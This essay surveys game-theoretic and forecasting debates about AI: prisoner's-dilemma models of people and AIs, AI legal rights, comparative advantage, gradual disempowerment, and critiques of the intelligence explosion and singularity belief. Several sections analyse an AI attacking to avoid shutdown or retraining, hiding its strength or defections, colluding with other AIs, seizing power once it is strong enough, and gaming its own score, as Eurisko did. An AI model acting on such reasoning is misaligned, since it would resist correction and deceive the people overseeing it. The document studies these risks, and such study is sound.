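In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, each gets R = 3. If both defect, each gets P = 1. If only one defects, the defector gets T = 5 and the other gets S = 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, so two selfish players both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

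The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think people and AIs are heading for this game. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) multiplies the same payoffs by 1,000 and lets each side attack or ignore the other. Switching an AI off or retraining it counts as an attack, because either would stop the AI from pursuing its goals. The law now lets an AI's owner do either at will, and the owner has good reason to if a replacement would be more useful. An AI that foresees this has reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

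The outlook improves if the players meet again and again. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one. A δ of 0.9 might reflect impatience, or a 10% chance that there will be no next round. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. Permanent cooperation is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

A player who defects now gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth

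T + δP / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

Two selfish players can therefore cooperate indefinitely if each gives the next round at least half the weight of this one. But an AI with a 60% chance of being retired before the next round, and no interest in what happens afterwards, gives that round at most 40% of the weight of this one, so it does better by defecting. Cooperation also breaks down if both players know which round will be the last. Neither has any future cooperation to lose in that round, so both will defect. This means they have no future cooperation to lose in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

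The threat of punishment works only if the other player notices the defection. If a player can defect for k rounds before the other finds out, the condition for lasting cooperation becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5. With three rounds of concealment, δ must be at least 0.79, and with ten it must be at least 0.93. An AI that is good at hiding its actions would therefore have to be very patient for cooperation to be its better strategy.

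### Many possible equilibria

Even very patient players may not end up cooperating. According to the folk theorem, patient players can sustain almost any pattern of play that gives each of them, on average, more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it, which is 1 in this game. Permanent cooperation meets this condition, but permanent defection is also an equilibrium, because no player gains by being the only one to cooperate.

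Some equilibria are peaceful but unfair. Suppose A defects in every second round while B always cooperates, so that A averages 4 per round and B averages 1.5. If any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection, B will accept it at δ = 0.9, because defecting would soon leave B with only 1 per round. Similarly, people could live peacefully for a long time with AIs that took most of the gains.

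AIs could also cooperate with one another at people's expense. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Institutional AI* that agents aligned separately may still come to collude when they interact, for instance by dividing a market between them. They propose public rules with monitors, rewards and sanctions that change the agents' incentives. In the one-round dilemma, defecting gains a player at most 2, so a fine of 10 would deter it if inspectors caught more than one defector in five. The fine would deter even players who give no weight to the future, but only if someone could collect it.

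AIs may have ways to cooperate that people lack. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists ways machine intelligence could change the ability to make credible commitments, modify oneself and model others. Suppose two programs can read each other's code before a single round of the dilemma, and each cooperates only if the other's code is identical to its own. Both get 3. If an owner secretly rewrote one of them to defect, the codes would no longer match, the other program would defect too, and the owner would get only 1. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, as Bostrom did, that an AI might even change its own goals to become a better partner. People cannot publish their source code, so these methods might help AIs cooperate with each other but not with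 people.

### When one side is much stronger

The threshold of 0.5 depends on the victim surviving to punish the defector. A much stronger player might be able to end the game with one attack and keep everything. With δ = 0.9, lasting peace is worth

3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30

to the stronger side, so it attacks if a single seizure is worth more than 30 after costs. Suppose a successful seizure would bring 50, a failed one nothing, and either would cost 5 to attempt. With a 50% chance of success, attacking is worth 0.5 × 50 − 5 = 20, and the stronger side keeps the peace. With an 80% chance it is worth 35, and the stronger side attacks. The switch comes at 70%, with no change in the attacker's values.

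Both sides may foresee the change. People who expect an AI to pass the 70% mark next year have reason to switch it off now, and the AI has reason to hide how strong it is. Salib and Goldstein therefore oppose giving AIs the right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their affairs private, though they support several other rights for AIs.

### Whether selfish AIs would last

The AI researcher Mark Waser thinks that a sufficiently far-sighted AI would see the value of cooperation for itself. In 2008 he answered Omohundro, who had warned that AIs without contrary goals would pursue resources like human sociopaths. *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* (Waser, 2014) restates his reply that disregard for others generally works only briefly, before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". The villagers' response corresponds to punishment in a repeated game. Waser also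 lists community as an instrumental goal, alongside survival and efficiency.

Fox and Shulman objected that an AI might be too powerful for people to threaten. Waser replied that several diverse minds do better than a single immense one, so sociability would "eventually" win even without threats. An AI could benefit from partners who think differently but, as Hendrycks pointed out, the best group might contain only AIs. Waser conceded that a badly designed AI could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem.

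His remedy is to build in moral emotions that the AI cannot edit, including an aversion to having no equals. He illustrates the danger of unlimited self-modification with Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983. One of its rules earned almost the highest score by listing itself as a co-discoverer whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Lenat had to put some of the code where the program could not change it. If an AI needs protected emotions to stay cooperative, though, its safety depends much more on the designer than on the AI's own foresight.

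Cannon is more cautious. He doubts that a superintelligence could persist if it were too inflexible to respond to the evolutionary pressures that have made people more benevolent, but he doesn't rule it out. He asks whether an AI could succeed at chess, war or making money if it destroyed the conditions that make those pursuits possible. This is a fair point about goals that require other players, but calculating more digits of pi doesn't require any. A regime that was bound to collapse could also last longer than the people living under it.

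Fox used people's treatment of horses to illustrate the limits of kindness based on usefulness, and Cannon replied that the animal rights movement was gaining influence. But campaigners protect animals because they care about them. Once tractors replaced farm horses, usefulness no longer gave farmers a reason to feed the horses. Cannon's reply gives some hope that AIs might come to care about people, but it doesn't show that they would benefit from cooperating. He agrees with Fox that engineers should build in benevolence rather than wait for it to emerge.

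### Legal rights that make peace pay

Salib and Goldstein want governments to change the payoffs by letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. They argue that threatening an AI with punishment is useless if it already expects its owner to switch it off, and that owning property would give it something to lose.

People and AIs could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because if either side broke it, there might be no court left to enforce it. They could still make ordinary deals, such as trading a new vaccine for computing time. Without enforceable contracts, each deal is a small prisoner's dilemma in which the buyer is tempted to take the goods without paying. A court can remove that temptation by making buyers who default pay.

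In their model each trade brings each side 3, while a successful attack brings 5,000 and ends trade for ever. After 1,667 trades, peace has paid more than the attack. Put together, the payoffs are:

| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People trade | People 0, AI 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

The total of 1,667 trades ignores discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just increase the number required. This is wrong for parties who are too impatient, because no number of trades would be enough for them. With a discount factor of δ per trade, an endless series of trades is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If the parties trade daily, this is a modest requirement, since it means giving next year about 80% of the weight of this year. If they trade once a year, they need to be almost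 perfectly patient and almost certain that the arrangement will survive.

The table also has two equilibria, mutual trade and mutual attack. Mutual attack is stable because a side that expects to be attacked gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Legal rights can make peace the better equilibrium, but each side still has to trust the other enough to choose it. If peace is worth 6,000, trading is the better choice only when the other side is at least 50% likely to trade. If peace is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein suggest that law could help by giving both sides an obvious arrangement to expect.

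Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. In one randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This is good evidence about human voters, but none of them could do every job the other side did, as a much stronger AI might. Salib and Goldstein mainly have in mind AIs of roughly human ability, which might win a war but would run a real risk of losing. For much stronger AIs, the proposal depends on whether people would still have anything to sell.

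### Trade with a weaker partner

People might still have something to offer AIs, even if AIs were better at everything. This is because of what economists call comparative advantage, which depends on how much each party gives up to do a job. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. Suppose, using invented figures, that in one hour a chip can either find 100 primes or guide a robot that services a rack of servers. A person needs ten hours to service the rack and could find one prime in that time. The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up 100 primes to service the rack, while the person gives up only one. If the AI instead trades the person a vaccine formula that takes 20 primes' worth of chip time to produce, it ends up with 80 more primes than if it had serviced the rack itself. A more capable AI would gain even more from the trade,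 because it could do more with the time saved.

But people also need food, heat and somewhere to live. Suppose the AI could use what the worker consumes during the job to run its chips for another x hours. Employing the worker now costs it 20 + 100x primes, and the trade pays only if

20 + 100x < 100, so x < 0.8

At x = 0.5 the AI still gains 30 primes. At x = 2 it loses 120 primes and would do better to take the resources and service the rack itself.

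This upkeep reduces the AI's gain only if the AI can take what people own. If it can't, the worker's food takes nothing from the AI, which still gains the original 80. Comparative advantage therefore shows that the AI does better by trading with people than by ignoring them, but it doesn't show that trading is better for the AI than taking their property.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They say an AI short of chips would instead have reason to hire people, who don't need chips to live. The distinction may not last, because a growing stock of chips needs more electricity. A person eats about 2.8 kilowatt-hours of food energy a day. Crops typically turn less than 1% of the sunlight falling on them into food, while solar panels turn about 20% into electricity. With solar panels,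 the land that feeds one person for a day could therefore run a one-kilowatt chip for at least 56 hours. If the AI were limited by land for solar panels, x would be at least 56 for a worker who serviced one rack a day.

### Institutions that need people

The legal proposal also depends on courts and governments continuing to protect people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People have influence in these roles because they can strike or refuse orders. If AI gradually takes over the roles, people lose that influence even if no AI attacks anyone or breaks a contract. Companies and states that still relied on people would be at a disadvantage against those that did not, so most would be under pressure to replace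 people too.

In the repeated game, this means that the reward for cooperating with people shrinks. Suppose it starts at 3 and falls by 10% each round. With δ = 0.9, peace is now worth

3 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 15.8

and no longer 30. A seizure worth 20 after costs, which would have been a bad bargain before, has become a good one. The stronger side might not need to seize anything, because it could win by offering people slightly less every year.

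Institutions can serve people for reasons other than needing them. Governments pay pensions to retired people and educate children with severe disabilities who may never earn a wage. But pensioners vote, and most people who run governments have parents and expect to grow old. Such protections could survive automation if the people who control the machines still cared about everyone else or had to answer to them. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is a strong reason not to count on economic usefulness to keep people safe, and it makes it more urgent to secure control over institutions while people still have some.

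### Training against a fixed world

These games assume that players understand others will respond to them. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual way of building AI teaches the opposite. Developers train a model on a fixed body of text, improve it against a fixed measure of success and test it on fixed questions, none of which react to what the model does. Trivedi and colleagues call this approach solipsistic, after the belief that only one's own mind exists.

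The mathematical model behind much of this training is the Markov decision process. At each step the system observes the state of the world, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state with fixed probabilities. Solitaire fits this model because no opponent reacts to the player's moves. Trivedi and colleagues argue that a system in use is instead in a Markov game, where several players have their own rewards and what happens next depends on all their choices. Poker is a closer comparison, because the best way to play depends on how the others play, and they will change their play when they see how a newcomer bets.

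Their opening example is a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Rival AI booking services make phantom reservations so that their own users are sure of a seat. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms respond to the apparent demand. Every system has worked as intended, but hundreds of people can't get dinner while tables stand empty in restaurants that are officially full.

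Trivedi and colleagues call the underlying problem the self-undermining property: the harder a system exploits a pattern in other people's past behaviour, the faster they change, and the pattern disappears. In their formal version, a small adjustment that raises the system's score in training lowers its score in use. Suppose an AI buys hotel rooms for resale, and past prices suggest a profit of $10 on each. Hotels notice the buying and raise their prices by 5 cents for every room it takes. If it buys n rooms, its profits are

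in training: 10n

in use: (10 − 0.05n) × n

In use, profit peaks at $500 with 100 rooms and falls to zero with 200, where it would be $2,000 according to the training score. Beyond 100 rooms, the training score keeps rising while actual profit falls.

Trivedi and colleagues prove that this happens when other players' reactions cost the system more than it gains directly. The proof doesn't show how often that is the case. Some reactions help the system, as when people learn to give an AI clearer instructions. An AI that could observe its losses might also learn to stop exploiting people, which is roughly what Waser expects.

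Game theory gives a reason to doubt the hope, which Cannon partly shares, that competition will weed out uncooperative AIs. Selection favours cooperation when the same partners meet repeatedly, recognise each other, and can build reputations and punish cheats before the damage mounts. But AI systems often deal with people anonymously or through intermediaries, and a company can retrain a system or release it under another name, so people may be unable to identify a system that cheated them and therefore unable to punish it permanently.

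Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a superintelligence could predict how everyone will react, because nobody has data on a system's effects before people begin to use it, and people may change their behaviour because they know a system is predicting it. They add that people may reject even a correct decision if they had no say in it. These are good reasons to doubt perfect prediction, but a system, like a salesperson, may benefit from predicting others only moderately well.

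AlphaZero learned chess by training against opponents that adapt, but chess is zero-sum, so it offers no practice in finding arrangements that benefit both sides. Trivedi and colleagues want developers to test AIs among people and programs that respond to them, and to design rules and institutions along with the models. They use "cooperation" more broadly than most writers, to mean the whole process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones, which can include competition. Their case is strongest for AIs that must deal with others who can react. An AI powerful enough to prevent any effective reaction would have much less reason to learn to cooperate in this sense.

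## Objections to the forecast of runaway machine intelligence

Most writers who fear or hope for an AI too powerful to restrain expect it to come from an intelligence explosion. Smart and Yudkowsky disagree about almost everything a superintelligence would want, but both expect machines to improve themselves until they far surpass people. Another group of critics rejects that premise. Most of them accept that AI matters a great deal and will keep improving, but they doubt that its improvements will lead to further improvements fast enough, and for long enough, to put machines far beyond human control.

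### Curves that level off

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis thinks that believers in the singularity have mistaken the beginning of an S-curve for endless exponential growth. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, gives the example of rabbits in a fenced field. The population grows slowly at first because few rabbits are breeding, and slowly at the end because the field is nearly full. At any moment, its rate of growth is proportional both to the growth so far and to the growth still to come. This gives the logistic curve

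X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and a the steepness. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the formula reduces to

X(t) ≈ M × e^(a(t − t₀))

which is ordinary exponential growth. With M = 100, a = 0.1 and t₀ = 50, the two curves compare as follows:

| Time | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
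| 10 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 70 | 88 | 739 |

At time 10, nobody could tell which curve the measurements were following. Modis thinks the difference becomes obvious once the S-curve reaches about 13% of its ceiling, which leaves roughly a sevenfold increase to come. He considers that far too little for a singularity.

Forecasters have previously made the mistake of extrapolating a growth curve to infinity. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to the growth of the world's population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population on that date was a little over eight billion. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) uses this example because some models of an intelligence explosion have the same shape. In one of Bostrom's models, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold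 by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

Modis is surely right that AI progress must level off eventually, but this doesn't show where. An S-curve with a ceiling of 100 and one with a ceiling of a million can look identical early on, if the higher one has a later midpoint. AI could therefore follow an S-curve and still pass human ability by a wide margin before progress slowed.

Modis has also put ceilings too low. He wrote that internet use in the United States had already reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, but more than 90% of Americans now use the internet. He expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow less than eightfold from its 2012 level. His latest example, an Intel processor, had 3.1 billion transistors, which implies a limit of about 25 billion. Thorstad reports 114 billion for 2022.

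Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, now counts AI as the latest of 14 milestones that began with the domestication of fire. He assumes they are all equally important and treats a shorter gap between milestones as a larger jump in complexity. A bell-shaped curve fits the first 13 well and puts AI near the peak. He expects the next milestone to come around 2050 and have a smaller effect than AI, with a slowdown after that.

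The fit depends heavily on which events he chose and how he dated them. The last four gaps are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. If he had dated the internet from 1983, when it adopted its present protocols, instead of 1995, the last two gaps would have been 34 and 40 years. A curve this sensitive to a historian's judgement is weak evidence about what AI will do in the next ten years.

### Harder ideas and slow steps

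Thorstad argues that growth should slow, partly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, where the easy fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in 1971.

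Harder ideas don't rule out an explosion, though, because self-improving AI would also add to the research effort. Suppose that each doubling of AI capability doubles the effort available, and that the first doubling takes a year. If every doubling needs 1.5 times as much effort as the one before, the next takes 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 years, the one after that 0.56 years, and the whole endless series fits into

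1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 years

Progress would be explosive until it reached physical limits. But if each doubling needs three times as much effort as the last, successive doublings take 1, 1.5 and 2.25 years, and progress slows.

Thorstad's own figures for chips look more like the explosive case. Effort rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took only about 15% more effort than the last. He answers that better chips do not make machines proportionately more intelligent. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He reports that in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains.

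This objection is a good reply to anyone who measures intelligence by counting transistors. But more chips can also run more copies of an AI. A laboratory that doubled the number of AIs doing research could easily gain more than 15% in useful effort, even if none of them became cleverer, depending on which parts of the research extra researchers can't speed up.

Thorstad calls these parts bottlenecks. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI does 90 of them ten times as fast. Those 90 hours shrink to 9, but the other 10 still take 10, so the project takes 19 hours. It goes about 5.3 times as fast, not ten times. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole goes faster by

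1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI instantly did 90 hours of a 100-hour project, the other 10 hours would remain, so the project could go at most ten times as fast. In AI research, the slow steps might include mining materials, building chip factories and generating electricity.

Bottlenecks are a strong reason to doubt an intelligence explosion that takes hours or days. They are a weaker reason to doubt one that takes years, because a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of AI research into a year. The slow share of the research may also shrink as AI learns to do more of the work.

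Thorstad also argues that believers in an intelligence explosion carry the burden of proof and haven't met it. To support the claim that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines, for instance, Chalmers noted that Alan Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the first days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, and that Turing was exceptional at designing machines, which is different from being exceptionally intelligent.

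### AI research by AI in 2026

Researchers no longer have to rely on analogies with drugs and chips, because AI now does part of the work of improving AI. *Research acceleration* (2026), published by OpenAI in September, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, estimates that its agents had completed, without help, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

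The average conceals large differences between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The work that AI can't do limits how much it speeds up research. By the bottleneck formula, if AI did 46% of a researcher's work instantly and the rest took as long as before, she would work about 1.9 times as fast. Even that overstates the speedup, because she would have to check the results, and the 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over.

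An estimate of actual progress at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is similar. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a report that Anthropic commissioned from METR, which tests AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. On those figures, Anthropic would have made 1.2 years' progress without AI, so AI made its research about 1.7 times as fast. Removing 40% of the work without speeding up the rest would have had the same effect. Anthropic had said in May that Claude wrote 80% of its merged code, so much of the work that limits progress must be something other than writing code. Salvaggio also points out that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful,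 shortly before the company was due to sell shares to the public.

These figures show that AI can contribute to its own improvement, and the rise from 23% to 46% in seven months was fast. The figures do not yet show an explosion, which would require each round of improvement to make the next come sooner. OpenAI itself expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and says a shortage of computing power may matter more as other obstacles disappear. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of its agents' output. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the six months to July needed at least one human intervention.

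Epoch AI found similar weaknesses when it tested models on its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects and designing graphics. The two leading models scored 65% on average in October, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. An AI would need to be able to choose what to investigate and notice what matters to direct its own improvement. But a model can speed up research without meeting an employee's standard, and tests of current models don't establish how far later ones will improve.

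AI's successes in mathematics challenge the critics more. AI systems have proved famous results that people had failed to prove for decades, and OpenAI has announced advances on long-standing open problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory. The claim that language models can only rearrange what people have already thought is no longer credible. The proofs also show a weakness in Thorstad's fishing analogy, because a different kind of researcher could solve problems that were too hard for humans. He is still right that each researcher, human or artificial, will tend to solve the easier problems first.

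However, a computer can check a formal proof quickly and with little computing power, while most AI research has no such easy check. Testing a new way to train a large model, for example, may take weeks on thousands of chips. The proofs therefore weaken the objection that AI cannot have good ideas much more than the objection about slow steps.

Several critics accept the new evidence but still object to the forecast. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in March that coding assistants were making formidable technical problems approachable, and he expected at least a year of rapid progress. But in *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) argues that self-improvement is real and still won't lead to a fast takeoff. The futurist Ramez Naam also questioned the expected takeoff in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). This position is narrower and easier to defend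 than doubting that AI can improve AI at all. It would be hard to maintain if the time between comparable advances kept shrinking while the number of researchers and chips stayed the same.

### Invention and adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put less weight on how quickly researchers can improve AI, and expect it to transform the world over decades and under human control, as electricity and the internet did. Inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to adopt it are separate steps, and adoption is usually slow. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around electric motors. Hospitals and other organisations where errors are dangerous have good reason to adopt AI even more slowly.

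Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A system's ability to affect the world depends partly on what people connect it to and allow it to do. They therefore think ordinary institutions can control AI through audits, monitoring, limits on access and legal liability. On this view, people can use an AI safely without first perfecting its values, just as a bank can employ cashiers without proving that every one is honest.

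The evidence from 2026 supports these objections for much of the economy. Hong and colleagues note that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. They explain that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models specifically to score well on them.

AI companies are an important exception because they can adopt their own inventions immediately. At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. If a feedback loop can run inside a few companies, caution at hospitals and factories would slow it mainly by reducing the money those companies have for chips.

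Ordinary controls also have mixed results inside these companies. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer after a security incident, which shows that a company can stop some of its work when it sees a danger. In August it restricted research on a model called Astra because of evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI analysed, but other models used about 85% of the freed capacity. The restriction may have made work on Astra safer, but it barely slowed the company's training overall.

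### What AI researchers believe

AI researchers disagree about where their field is going. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They asked how AI would speed up AI research, whether to expect an intelligence explosion, whether companies would release such systems, and what governments should do.

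Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 expressed some doubt about explosive growth on technical grounds. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

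Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One company researcher said insiders had watched objections fail year after year. An academic said people who raised such ideas at a university risked looking like crackpots. Both groups have reasons to be biased. Company staff know more about the newest systems, but their employers gain from exciting investors, and believers are more likely to join such companies. Academics are freer to doubt but may be judging older models.

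Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part. They found some participants by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", and others through recommendations and professional contacts. Such a sample is useful for discovering the reasons on each side, but it does not give a good estimate of how many researchers hold each view, and Field and colleagues do not claim to have measured what AI researchers in general believe.

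Field's earlier study, *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), surveyed 111 AI experts. Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least worried experts also tended to know the fewest ideas from AI safety, so many of them cannot have considered and rejected the argument from instrumental convergence, at least under that name. This pattern doesn't show that learning about the argument would change their minds, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it.

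A much larger survey, run by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2023, had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI conferences. *Artificial Intelligence*, by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, cites the survey's forecast of a 50% chance of superhuman general-purpose AI by 2047. When asked instead about machines able to do every human occupation better and more cheaply than people, respondents gave a 50% chance by 2116. A machine that could do every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast. They also answered before AI agents became common in research laboratories.

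Surveys can show that many experts take rapid self-improvement seriously and that experts disagree about it, which is a reason not to dismiss either side as ignorant. But nobody has seen an intelligence explosion begin or fail to begin under the conditions that matter, so experts have had no chance to learn from mistaken forecasts. Knowing how to train models also does not make someone an expert on what a superintelligence would value.

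### More time to correct mistakes

If the critics are right, one AI is less likely to leave all its rivals behind and become a singleton. Thorstad notes that a slower rise gives competitors time to catch up and people time to learn about AI and react. A slower rise also helps preserve the conditions for lasting cooperation, because the victims of a betrayal are more likely to survive and punish it.

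Gradual progress would also give developers more chances to correct bad values. At about three months per model, 20 years of gradual progress would allow about 80 attempts, compared with about six in 18 months of explosive growth. More attempts help only if developers can tell that something is wrong. Bales and colleagues warn of systems that seem safe during development and become dangerous once in use. If each new model is also better at hiding its faults, developers might mainly learn to fix the faults they can see, even with 80 attempts.

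Slower progress would not by itself make an AI care about people. An AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi would still have that goal if it took decades to build. AI could also become dangerous without an intelligence explosion, or even superhuman intelligence. Bales and colleagues point out that software is easy to copy, so a large population of capable AIs could gain great power by cooperating. People might also hand over power voluntarily, as an army might give AI control of its drones.

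The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear doesn't require an intelligence explosion either. Slow change would give people many opportunities to stop it, but the danger might never seem urgent enough for them to act.

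## Criticism of the singularity as a belief system

Thorstad, Modis, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue about machines and economies, including how long growth can continue and how fast people adopt inventions. Other critics study the people who expect a singularity, asking where the idea came from, who pays to spread it and what its believers get out of it. They work from books, old mailing lists, grants and the histories of organisations. These sources can be strong evidence about people, because the documents survive and anyone can check them, but they are at best indirect evidence about machines.

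### Lanier and the computer as a model for everything

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, attacked the singularity from inside the computer industry. Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, called his target "cybernetic totalism" and divided it into six beliefs:

1. Patterns of information are the best way to understand reality.
2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience does not exist, or does not matter.
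4. Darwin's theory, or something like it, explains all creativity and culture.
5. Faster hardware will make software better as well as faster.
6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, and computers will soon overwhelm everything else, including people, perhaps in about 2020.

Lanier thought the sixth belief would follow from the others if not for the limitations of real computers. A small change can break a large program. He had once owned a laptop that took an hour to index his files. Ten years later, a much faster one took all night, partly because disk capacity had grown more than read speed.

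Ray Kurzweil, a futurist whose books Lanier was attacking, replied in *One Half an Argument*, published by Edge. He agreed with Lanier about subjective experience, so a person can evidently expect the singularity without holding all six beliefs.

Lanier's technical prediction has not held up well. He wrote that people had shown no sign of being able to write software that would start computers designing their own successors. Nobody wrote such software line by line, but training produced models that now write most of Anthropic's code.

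Lanier's warning about people has held up better. In Alan Turing's famous test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell them apart. Lanier pointed out that a machine could also pass because the judge had become less intelligent. He thought this was already happening to Americans who borrowed money they did not need because a crude credit-rating program would reward them for it. AI is now far more than the "belief system" he took it for, but his warning still applies because people can defer too much to a good program as well as to a bad one.

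### The parallel with religious apocalypse

Lanier calls the singularity "an apocalyptic idea" in *Jaron Lanier on Staying Human*, an extract from his 2010 book *You Are Not a Gadget*. The religion scholar Robert Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI*, published the same year, uses the popular books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec to develop the comparison with apocalyptic religion.

An essay from the Social Science Research Council draws on Geraci to compare the singularity with religious stories. In both, the mind is trapped in a flawed, mortal body. Believers accept a coming upheaval as the necessary beginning of something better. Then God, or engineers in the case of the singularity, will create a paradise in which people have escaped their old limits.

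The resemblance is real, but ordinary predictions can share it. A surgeon may tell a patient that her hip is failing, that the operation will be unpleasant and that she will walk without pain afterwards. She has reason to believe him because he can point to earlier patients, whereas there is no earlier singularity to point to. Geraci's comparison helps explain why readers found the forecast attractive despite this lack of evidence. It also suggests checking for errors that hopeful people tend to make, such as expecting the singularity within their own lifetimes.

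### The TESCREAL charge

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres added money and institutions to the argument. Their 2024 paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle asks why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task. The acronym stands for seven movements:

- Transhumanism.
- Extropianism, a libertarian form of transhumanism that began in the late 1980s.
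- Singularitarianism, the belief that an intelligence explosion is coming.
- Cosmism, which in its modern form hopes that minds freed from biology will spread through the universe and re-engineer it.
- Rationalism, here meaning the community that formed around the forum LessWrong.
- Effective Altruism, which uses evidence and calculation to look for the ways of doing the most good.
- Longtermism, the view that influencing the far future matters more than almost anything happening today.

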